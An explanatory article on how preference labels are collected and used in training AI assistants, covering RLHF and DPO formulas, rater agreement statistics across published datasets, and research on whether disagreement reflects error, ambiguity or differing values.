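# Noisy and changing preference labels in the training of AI assistants

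## What is a preference label, and how does it shape an assistant?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. At that stage it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through several further stages of training, together called post-training. One of these stages uses comparisons, in which a person (a rater) or a language model standing in for a person (an AI judge) picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The record of that choice is a preference label.

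The best-known way of learning from these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says developers turn to preferences "when there is no right answer", and gives the example of choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish. Judging is also easier than writing, so a rater who could not write a good poem can often recognise one.

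Raters make mistakes, share habits of judgement, want different things and change their minds. How much these problems matter depends on how training uses the labels.

### From the rater's screen to a pair of texts

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised September 2026) gives a prompt that will serve as a running example. A user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. One possible answer bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise a few times and get some sleep. A warmer answer acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick practice run and a night's rest. Suppose a rater sees both and clicks on the warmer one.

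Raters may record more than a simple choice between two answers. In Anthropic's early work, they placed each pair on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while the public comparison site Arena lets people call a draw. Developers usually reduce the judgement to which answer won, so most of this detail is lost before training. Each training example then consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the other, and both may be wrong or both excellent.

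*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, selected through a screening test. They wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, which were used to begin training the language model to follow instructions. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, and even a ranking of four answers contains six pairs. The final stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because a reward model trained on the rankings scored the answers. Raters preferred the largest resulting model to the original GPT-3 of the same size in about 85% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the method fits a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own contractors and researchers.

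### Turning choices into scores

A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score $r$, for a prompt and an answer. Raters never supply such numbers, so the developer needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

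Here $x$ is the prompt, and the left-hand side is the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. That chance depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score has no meaning by itself, and adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give 50%. If the warm answer scores 1 point more than the blunt one, the chance that a rater picks it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A lead of 2 points gives 88%.

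Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the rater's actual choice. If the warm answer is 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31 for a label in its favour and 1.31 for a label favouring the blunt answer. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset, which makes surprising labels less surprising.

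### Further training, and the penalty for leaving the reference model

The assistant now writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Left unchecked, this goes wrong. The scores are trustworthy only for the sort of text that raters compared, and a model that chases them far enough arrives at text of a kind that no rater ever saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the reference model, the model as it stood before preference training:

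$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the assistant $\pi$ produces. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the assistant's own answers, of the log ratio of an answer's probability under the assistant to its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the assistant is penalized for moving away from the reference model. This penalty has been used for as long as the method has been applied to language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which people picked the best of four answers, already included it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023)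 write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model where the scores are accurate, and also preserves variety by stopping the assistant from collapsing onto a few top-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution. The best possible assistant gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a 1-point lead multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the warm answer over the blunt one by e, about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, roughly 22,000. The 73% therefore describes the raters, not how often the assistant will be warm. A real training run may not reach the exact solution, but a weak penalty can make the assistant almost always give the kind of answer that only a moderate majority of raters prefer.

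### Direct preference optimisation

The same solution allows a shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the score in terms of the assistant:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. It depends on the prompt alone, however, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting what is left into the reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

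$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This method uses no separate reward model. An answer's implicit score is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the assistant and its probability under the reference model. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit scores currently rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

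In the presentation example, DPO trains the assistant directly on the rater's click. The older method used the click to train a reward model, then trained the assistant on that model's scores for new answers. DPO is much simpler to run, and it spread quickly among developers of open models from late 2023. Lambert nonetheless judges that reinforcement learning has continued to prevail despite being more complex.

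### Who supplies the labels

Paid raters are the expensive source of labels. Lambert estimates that one human label in 2026 costs at least $1, and sometimes more than $10. He says a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and he expects the buyer to discard much of the early batches. At those prices, the contract buys at most 500,000 labels, or 50,000 if each costs $10.

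User feedback costs the developer almost nothing per judgement, and the supply grows with traffic. Some developers occasionally show users two answers side by side and ask which is better, which yields a true preference label. The more common thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so neither of the losses above can use it directly. Developers must either build pairs from these ratings or use a method designed for single-answer feedback, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. Companies differ in whether they train on user feedback or only use it to compare versions of a product.

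By Lambert's figures, an AI judge costs less than a cent per label, so ten thousand dollars would buy over a million AI labels but at most ten thousand human ones. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was an early large-scale use of AI judges. The judge received a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and chose the answer that better fitted the principle.

As a rule of thumb, Lambert calls human labels "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels "low-noise and high-bias". The bias in human labels is low only by comparison, since his chapter on data collection lists flattery, length and formatting among the biases to watch for. As late as 2023, Kirk, Bean and colleagues reviewed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and still thought it unclear how to collect feedback on subjective judgements efficiently and without bias.

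### Four reasons for a split vote

Suppose we have 100 labels for the two answers to the panicking user, and 73 are for the warm one. The other 27 could have at least four different causes.

- Random error. Every rater prefers the warm answer, but 27 misread the screen or clicked on the wrong side. The slips follow no pattern, and with enough labels the majority still points the right way. The sensible response is to disregard the 27.
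- Systematic error. On reflection the raters would split evenly, but the warm answer is longer, and length attracts 23 extra votes. Here the 73 are the problem. Collecting more labels only confirms the mistake, because the error favours the same feature each time.
- Real disagreement. Seventy-three people want comfort and 27 want brisk instructions. Nobody has made a mistake, and the best assistant might answer the two groups differently.
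- Change over time. The first 73 labels date from last year, when raters liked reassurance. The latest 27 come from raters who have grown tired of it. Each label was right on the day, and the recent minority may be the better guide to what people want now.

The standard loss treats all four alike. Its inputs are a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, with no field for who chose, when, or how confidently. If a share $p$ of the labels favours the warm answer, the average loss is lowest where

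$$\sigma(r_{\text{warm}} - r_{\text{blunt}}) = p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r_{\text{warm}} - r_{\text{blunt}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 73% split produces a 1-point lead in score, whichever of the four explanations is true. The same is true of DPO, because its loss is the same function with the assistant's probabilities in place of the scores. When each pair receives only one label, the split may not be visible in the data, because the 27 dissenting choices are scattered among different prompts. The reward model then pools evidence from many similar pairs.

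The term "noisy labels" does not distinguish between these cases. Lambert lists as an open question in the field whether disagreement between raters counts as noise or as signal. He also asks whether the repetitive work of labelling shifts a rater's preferences. If it does, those preferences would change over the course of a single contract.

### Preference labels beside checks and rubrics in 2026

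In 2022 post-training centred on preference labels. It now also uses two other kinds of reward. The first is the automatically checkable reward, where a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. Lambert's survey of published recipes shows the shift. Tülu 3, a 2024 open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million preference pairs and only some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained R1, a 2025 reasoning model, with large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems first, and used preference reward models only in the last stage, to refine the result. By Lambert's account, several 2026 reports, including those on DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, describe training separate specialist models and then merging their skills into one model.

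Preference labels are still used to train assistants on qualities that a program cannot check, mostly tone, style and others that are hard to put into numbers. It is hard to establish how large a part of training this is at the leading companies. Lambert reports that these companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models.

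The other new method uses a rubric, a written list of criteria for one prompt. An AI judge marks an answer against each item. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request for five mysterious museum artefacts, which has hard rules (exactly five objects, each from a different culture and period) and looser principles such as engaging language. *RUBAS* (2026), which applies rubrics to the safety of AI agents, presents them as a structured alternative to both preference rewards and pass-or-fail checks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

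Some rubric methods also depend on preference labels indirectly. *C2* (2026) trains both a rubric writer and a judge from binary preferences, and lets the judge reject rubrics it classifies as untrustworthy. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on image-generating systems, by default produces five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair, then checks whether a rubric supports the labelled choice. Unlike a score alone, this lets people read the reasons behind a preference. But the check treats the label as correct. If the rater picked the warm answer for its length, a rubric that rewards thoroughness will pass the check.

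## How often do people disagree about the same pair of answers?

Most preference datasets hold a single label per pair, so researchers measure disagreement by giving a sample of the pairs to two or more people. In most published figures, raters agree on the better of two assistant answers between 60% and 80% of the time, compared with 50% for two people choosing at random.

### Agreement rate, kappa and alpha

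The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same answer. Some of that agreement is luck, and how much depends on how the raters spread their choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for the luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the rate we would expect if each rater kept their usual mix of choices but ignored the answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

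Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs, and each chooses the left-hand answer half the time. They would agree on 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of pairs by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.4. Suppose two other raters compare a new model with an old one, and each prefers the new model 90% of the time. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs by chance, so if they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.17. They agree more often than the first two raters, but mainly because both nearly always favour the new model. When one of them prefers the old model, the other agrees only a quarter of the time.

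Some statisticians consider this correction too harsh. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but assumes that raters guess only occasionally. In the second example, it estimates chance agreement at 18% and gives a score of 0.82 for the same choices. Its weighted version, AC2, suits rating scales, and *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) applies it to scores from 1 to 5.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

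$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skip items, and can give small disagreements on a scale less weight than large ones.

Cohen's kappa suits two raters who judged the same items, while Fleiss' kappa suits several raters choosing among unordered options. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on AI caregivers, uses Fleiss' kappa and alpha to measure agreement among the three people who judged each of 400 pairs of dementia-care conversations, and Cohen's kappa to compare their majority choice with an AI judge's. Researchers often apply these measures more loosely. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, used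 Cohen's kappa with about 1,000 raters because few of them had rated the same items. That reason is odd, since alpha can handle missing ratings. They chose a version that squares the distance between two scores, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

### From agreement to error

With some strong assumptions, an agreement rate gives an estimate of how often raters are wrong. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that every rater misses it at the same rate $e$, and that their errors are independent. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

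$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2P(\text{agree}) - 1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 73% implies that about 16% of labels are wrong, and a rate of 63% implies that about 25% are. This ten-point drop in agreement therefore means about 50% more wrong labels.

This calculation can detect random errors but not systematic errors that raters share. If every rater always picked the longer answer, they would agree on every pair, and the formula would give an error rate of zero.

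When some pairs are harder than others, the formula underestimates the average error. Suppose 46% of pairs are so obvious that nobody gets them wrong, and raters choose at random on the other 54%. They agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which again makes 73%. But the average error is 27%, well above the 16% the formula gives.

Some pairs have no right answer. If raters split 73 to 27, as they did over the panicking user, two of them drawn at random agree 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time. The formula converts this into an error rate of 27%, which is just the size of the minority. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) records the share of raters who preferred the majority's answer in each pair, so it doesn't have to assume that one answer is right. This requires at least two labels per pair, so most comparisons in one of its datasets could not be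 used.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's paper on summarizing Reddit posts, allows a rough check on the calculation. A single paid rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If raters had made independent errors at the rates implied by the project's agreement figures, voting would have raised agreement to about 79%. If all the disagreement had come from coin-toss pairs, voting would not have helped. The actual figure of 77% is closer to the first prediction, although the margins of error were several points wide.

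### The ceiling on reward accuracy

Wrong labels in the test set also limit how good a reward model can appear. Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model ranks the answers as the label does. If 16% of the labels are wrong, a reward model that always identifies the better answer scores only 84%. If raters agree only 63% of the time, the same model scores about 75%.

This ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because only one of the two judgements being compared contains errors. However, if the disagreement comes entirely from coin-toss pairs, the ceiling equals the agreement rate. As long as raters judge each pair independently of one another, 73% agreement puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%. If raters share a systematic error, such as a liking for longer answers, a model that has learned it can outscore one that always picks the better answer.

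Results from Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) fit this account. Raters marked how strongly they preferred the chosen answer. On the safety test set, the safety reward model matched 94.3% of labels when the rater had called the chosen answer "significantly better", but only 55.3% when the rater had found the difference negligible or was unsure. The corresponding figures for helpfulness were 80.7% and 54.7%. Raters also agreed with one another more often on the clearer pairs. Some of the drop in accuracy may still be due to the model's limitations, because close pairs are hard for models too. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also reports accuracies of only 55% to 63% for models from several developers on human preferences between similar answers.

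Accuracy on one set of labels can also be a poor guide to accuracy on another. The best reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.0% on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 curated pairs, but 67.4% on a group of older preference datasets. Among the models in their comparison with both scores, RewardBench accuracy ranged from 66% to 92%, while accuracy on the older sets ranged only from 65% to 78%. A low limit on the accuracy any model can reach on the older sets could explain this pattern, and so could raters whose preferences differed from those the models had learned.

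### Early figures, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI's 2019 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that an author and a hired rater picked the same text 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% of the time on summaries, each within 5 points. They were choosing among four texts, where chance agreement is 25%, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the higher later ones. After correction for chance, 44% agreement among four options is equivalent to about 63% between two.

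In the 2020 summarisation project, paid raters agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. On one subset, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. The researchers' agreement fell to about 65% on the hardest pairs, where both summaries were highly random samples from the same model. It rose to about 80% when they compared a model's summary with a human-written one, and to about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion may have revealed details that one person had missed, or people may simply have given in to each other.

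Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. These contractors had passed a screening test for sensitivity to harmful content and to different groups' preferences. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so passing it evidently did not make people agree more.

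In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Their choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, compared with 73% to 77% between researchers and paid raters in OpenAI's summarisation project. Anthropic called its own figure poor. It had vetted workers by the quality of their writing rather than by agreement, and about 20 people had supplied some 80% of the data when it drew up its list of preferred workers.

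Meta had three people judge each comparison when it tested Llama 2 against other models on more than 4,000 prompts. The raters used a seven-point scale, and their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. Agreement was lowest when the two models were about equally good, as with the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, and highest when one was clearly better.

### Datasets with several labels per pair

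The most detailed evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed individual raters' labels in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and four raters compared the answers in each pair. HelpSteer2 had about 12,000 pairs before its makers removed those with high disagreement. Three to five raters scored the two answers in each pair separately, and Zhang and colleagues took the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, but left out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

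| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences in both directions | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted Cohen's kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

MultiPref has more disagreement overall, but raters in HelpSteer2 more often prefer opposite answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the divergence to differing tastes and unclear prompts rather than mistakes. They tested standard reward models against every rater's label and found accuracy of only 64% to 68%.

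Two more recent Nvidia figures are much higher. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 over 40,476 pairs, and 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier set of direct comparisons. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on the newer set, with three to five judging each pair on a six-point scale. The 0.890 describes the dataset after cleaning, so it does not measure how often people disagree. For each pair, the team kept only the three labels closest to one another, then discarded the pair if even those were more than two points apart. If five raters chose between just A and B, keeping the closest three labels would always give perfect agreement, even if all five chose at random. The six-point scale makes this effect less extreme.

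In HelpSteer2, kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the makers clarified the guidelines, dropped outlying labels and removed unreliable raters. It rose to 0.791 after they also discarded about a tenth of the samples for high disagreement. In total, they and their vendor threw out roughly half of all the labels. Some of the gain came from clearer instructions, but the published figures do not separate that part from the effect of removing labels that disagreed.

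### Ties, scales and tasks

Counting ties differently can change an agreement rate by more than 20 points. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) gave 209 pairs of answers from a model by the Chinese company Baichuan to two groups, a trained, highly educated in-house team and members of the general public. Each group judged the first answer better, worse or the same. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, only one group saw a difference.

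Other projects would have scored these judgements differently. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives half a point when only one rater calls a tie, and found agreement of 0.72 between its own raters on that basis. OpenAI's summarisation team left out any comparison on which either person was indifferent. The Baichuan results can be recalculated under both rules:

| Rule | Agreement on the Baichuan pairs |
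|---|---|
| A tie against a preference counts as disagreement | 70% |
| A tie against a preference earns half a point | 83% |
| Drop every pair on which either group chose a tie | 92% |

Yan and colleagues also report 77% agreement and 6.5% opposite verdicts for better-or-worse items only. The remaining items, roughly 16.5%, must still have had a tie from one group.

The number of raters also affects the disagreement rate. If each rater independently errs on 16% of pairs, two raters disagree on 27% of pairs, but at least one of four raters dissents on half of them. MultiPref's 39% is therefore not directly comparable to the 27% disagreement between pairs of InstructGPT contractors.

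Scores on a rating scale also depend on how each person uses the numbers. Two raters may both prefer the warm reply, yet one scores the two replies 5 and 4 while the other gives them 3 and 2. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support people's control over their own lives, had 468 online workers assess 900 single answers. Alpha between one person and the average of the others was 0.320. In HelpSteer3, raters from one vendor most often called an answer "better", while those from a second vendor mostly rated the two answers as equal or nearly so. Wang and colleagues suspect that the raters were trained differently, but the second vendor's prompts may also have been easier. The 90% problem can also arise with scales. Kappa for coherence in HelpSteer2 was initially 0.169, probably because nearly every answer was coherent and raters had little variation to agree on.

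Agreement also depends on what people have to judge. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found 69.0% agreement on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when raters judged them separately, but 61.7% when they gave one verdict covering both. In *HREF* (2024), where 16 screened graduates supplied four labels per pair, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. Raters in *TaP* (2025) came close to 80% on 300 pairs, even with ties allowed. A precise procedure can raise agreement further. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people using a fixed comparison procedure were unanimous on 70 of 100 pairs, even though they had four labels to choose from (Fleiss' kappa 0.71).

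Zhang and colleagues found that people often split over creative writing requests, where disagreement would seem most likely. In HelpSteer3, the kappas for code and general requests are nearly the same (0.897 and 0.896), although one might expect less disagreement about code because it either works or fails. These kappas were calculated after heavy filtering, so they are little evidence of how often programmers disagree. To compare two groups of raters fairly, researchers would have to give both the same unfiltered pairs, with the same options and the same rule for ties.

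## Is a disagreement a mistake, an unclear question or a difference in values?

An agreement rate shows how often raters disagree but not why. To find the causes, some researchers have read the contested pairs to see what could have divided the raters, and others have asked the same person the same question again.

### Reading the contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues read 100 of the diverging pairs from each of their two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa 0.59 and 0.58). A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

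| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| | Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| | The assistant's claimed abilities | 4% | 4% |
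| | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken answers | 14% | 24% |

One user asked the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One answer said in ordinary prose that it was a server, while the other imitated one by printing a command prompt. Either is a fair reading of the request. Another user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

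The "errors" in the last row are mistakes in the answers, which some raters missed or thought unimportant. That row is therefore the table's closest estimate of the share of rater mistakes, at 14% and 24% of contested pairs. These low shares fit the paper's conclusion that most disagreement isn't error, but its method can't rule out carelessness. If a rater clicks on the wrong side by accident, the two answers still differ in length or layout, and the disagreement can be wrongly attributed to that difference. The table shows that raters had reasonable grounds to disagree on most of these pairs, but not that they disagreed for those reasons.

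### Asking the same person twice

A rater with settled preferences should make the same choice when shown the same pair of answers again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use stored facts about a user, includes a small test of this. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when they had first rated one answer only slightly better. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 57% to 79%.

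Still, 68% is within the usual range for agreement between two different people. If each participant had a fixed preference and made independent slips, the slip rate would be 20%, by the formula from the previous section. Some apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals answering inconsistently.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 online participants chose between pairs of AI answers. On 200 trials, four per participant, the researchers secretly swapped the answers after the choice and asked participants to justify the one they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. A rater's stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to why they chose an answer. The result doesn't show that the choices were arbitrary, because two AI answers to the same prompt can be hard to tell apart from memory. Some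 participants who noticed no swaps also gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many survey respondents who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly random replies. Such replies are called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant, without holding an opinion. With a constructed preference, the person does form a view, but works it out on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so the wording of the question can change the answer. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate.

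Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference data contain a lot of both. They want developers to check whether a rating expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with other people's ratings.

### The evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets of scores out of 100. In PRISM, people from 75 countries scored assistants' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were. The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

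Neither figure measures only inconsistency. In 70 of the 136 PRISM cases, the rater was scoring two different answers to the same prompt, and one may have been better. The result also depends heavily on which pairs are included, since an appendix gives 54.9% for a much larger pool. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 observations came from prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues thought differed in harmfulness, such as a milder and a more graphic request for a story about cruelty to a cat.

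A stricter PRISM test kept only the cases where the same person had scored an identical answer from the same model at least twice, with a gap of 15 points or more. That left 44 cases:

- They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- Another 14 (32%) were constructed preferences. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced one time and evasive the next.
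- Four were measurement artefacts, meaning that the rater had probably misread the task. In one, an assistant merely repeated the user's words, and the rater scored this 47 once and 1 the other time.
- The last was a real but unsettled opinion about a political statement.

The 57% is a share of only the large gaps between repeated ratings, and the study doesn't report how often people's scores stayed close. The classification also relied on the researchers' own view of whether anybody could have a preference about the content, so it was almost true by definition that all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries were non-attitudes. Someone who has no idea what score a greeting deserves might still choose the same one of two greetings every time.

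PluriHarms also included three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, at least in the judgement of the one researcher who compared them. In 16.7% of 281 observations, the rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. For a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters changed their scores by that much, but the changes cancelled out and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did, and the average fell from 79.6 with one wording to 64.7 with the other. Extra raters would average out the noise in the security question but would not remove the shift in the reactor question, because the wording moved people mostly in one direction.

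Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. The steadier half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. In a simulation reported in an appendix, with five raters per prompt, 17 verdicts flipped when all five came from the steadier half and 11 flipped when all five came from the other half.

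However, this measure doesn't use repeated questions. It counts someone who gives every privacy request a 90 as consistent, and someone who rates minor privacy problems differently from serious ones as inconsistent. Filtering by it may therefore remove lenient or careful judges rather than confused ones. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

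### When more than one answer is acceptable

Ghafouri and colleagues worry that developers treat noise as values. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) worry about the opposite mistake, which they illustrate with the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A rater may have a good historical reason to prefer either date, and calling the minority choice an error would ignore that reason.

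Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as language, religion and work. Three people reviewed the three answers to each prompt and marked each answer acceptable or not, instead of choosing a winner. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the answers were each acceptable to two or more people. On 44 prompts, answers tied for the most approvals, so any single winner would have been arbitrary. They point out that a forced choice always produces a winner, even when people would have been happy with either answer.

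Chance alone could produce a figure close to the 79%. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three people accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted one that discussed the language's place in national identity. But these are selected examples, and someone who accepts two answers may still prefer one of them. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model, so they could not show what difference the discarded answers would have made.

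A poll they cite is a clearer case of divided values. In the Merdeka Center's 2024 survey of young Malaysians, 49% supported privileges for Malays and other indigenous groups, and 48% favoured equal treatment regardless of race or religion. Answers also varied by region and ethnicity, which would not happen if people had answered at random. A reward model fitted to those shares would give the two positions almost equal scores, as it would if people had no preference between them.

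### What a single score learns from a mixed population

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affected a label but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's background, their mood, or what they took "helpful" to mean.

Take the panicking user again, and suppose the split is 60 to 40 in favour of the warm answer. In one population, 60% of raters always choose the warm answer and 40% always choose the blunt one. In another, everybody leans slightly towards warmth and picks the warm answer 60% of the time. The score difference is the same in both:

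$$r_{\text{warm}} - r_{\text{blunt}} = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives both answers equally often, further training can turn this lead into odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, in favour of the warm answer. This does little harm if users have only mild preferences, but if they form two groups with firm preferences, 40% of users would get the answer they want less than 2% of the time.

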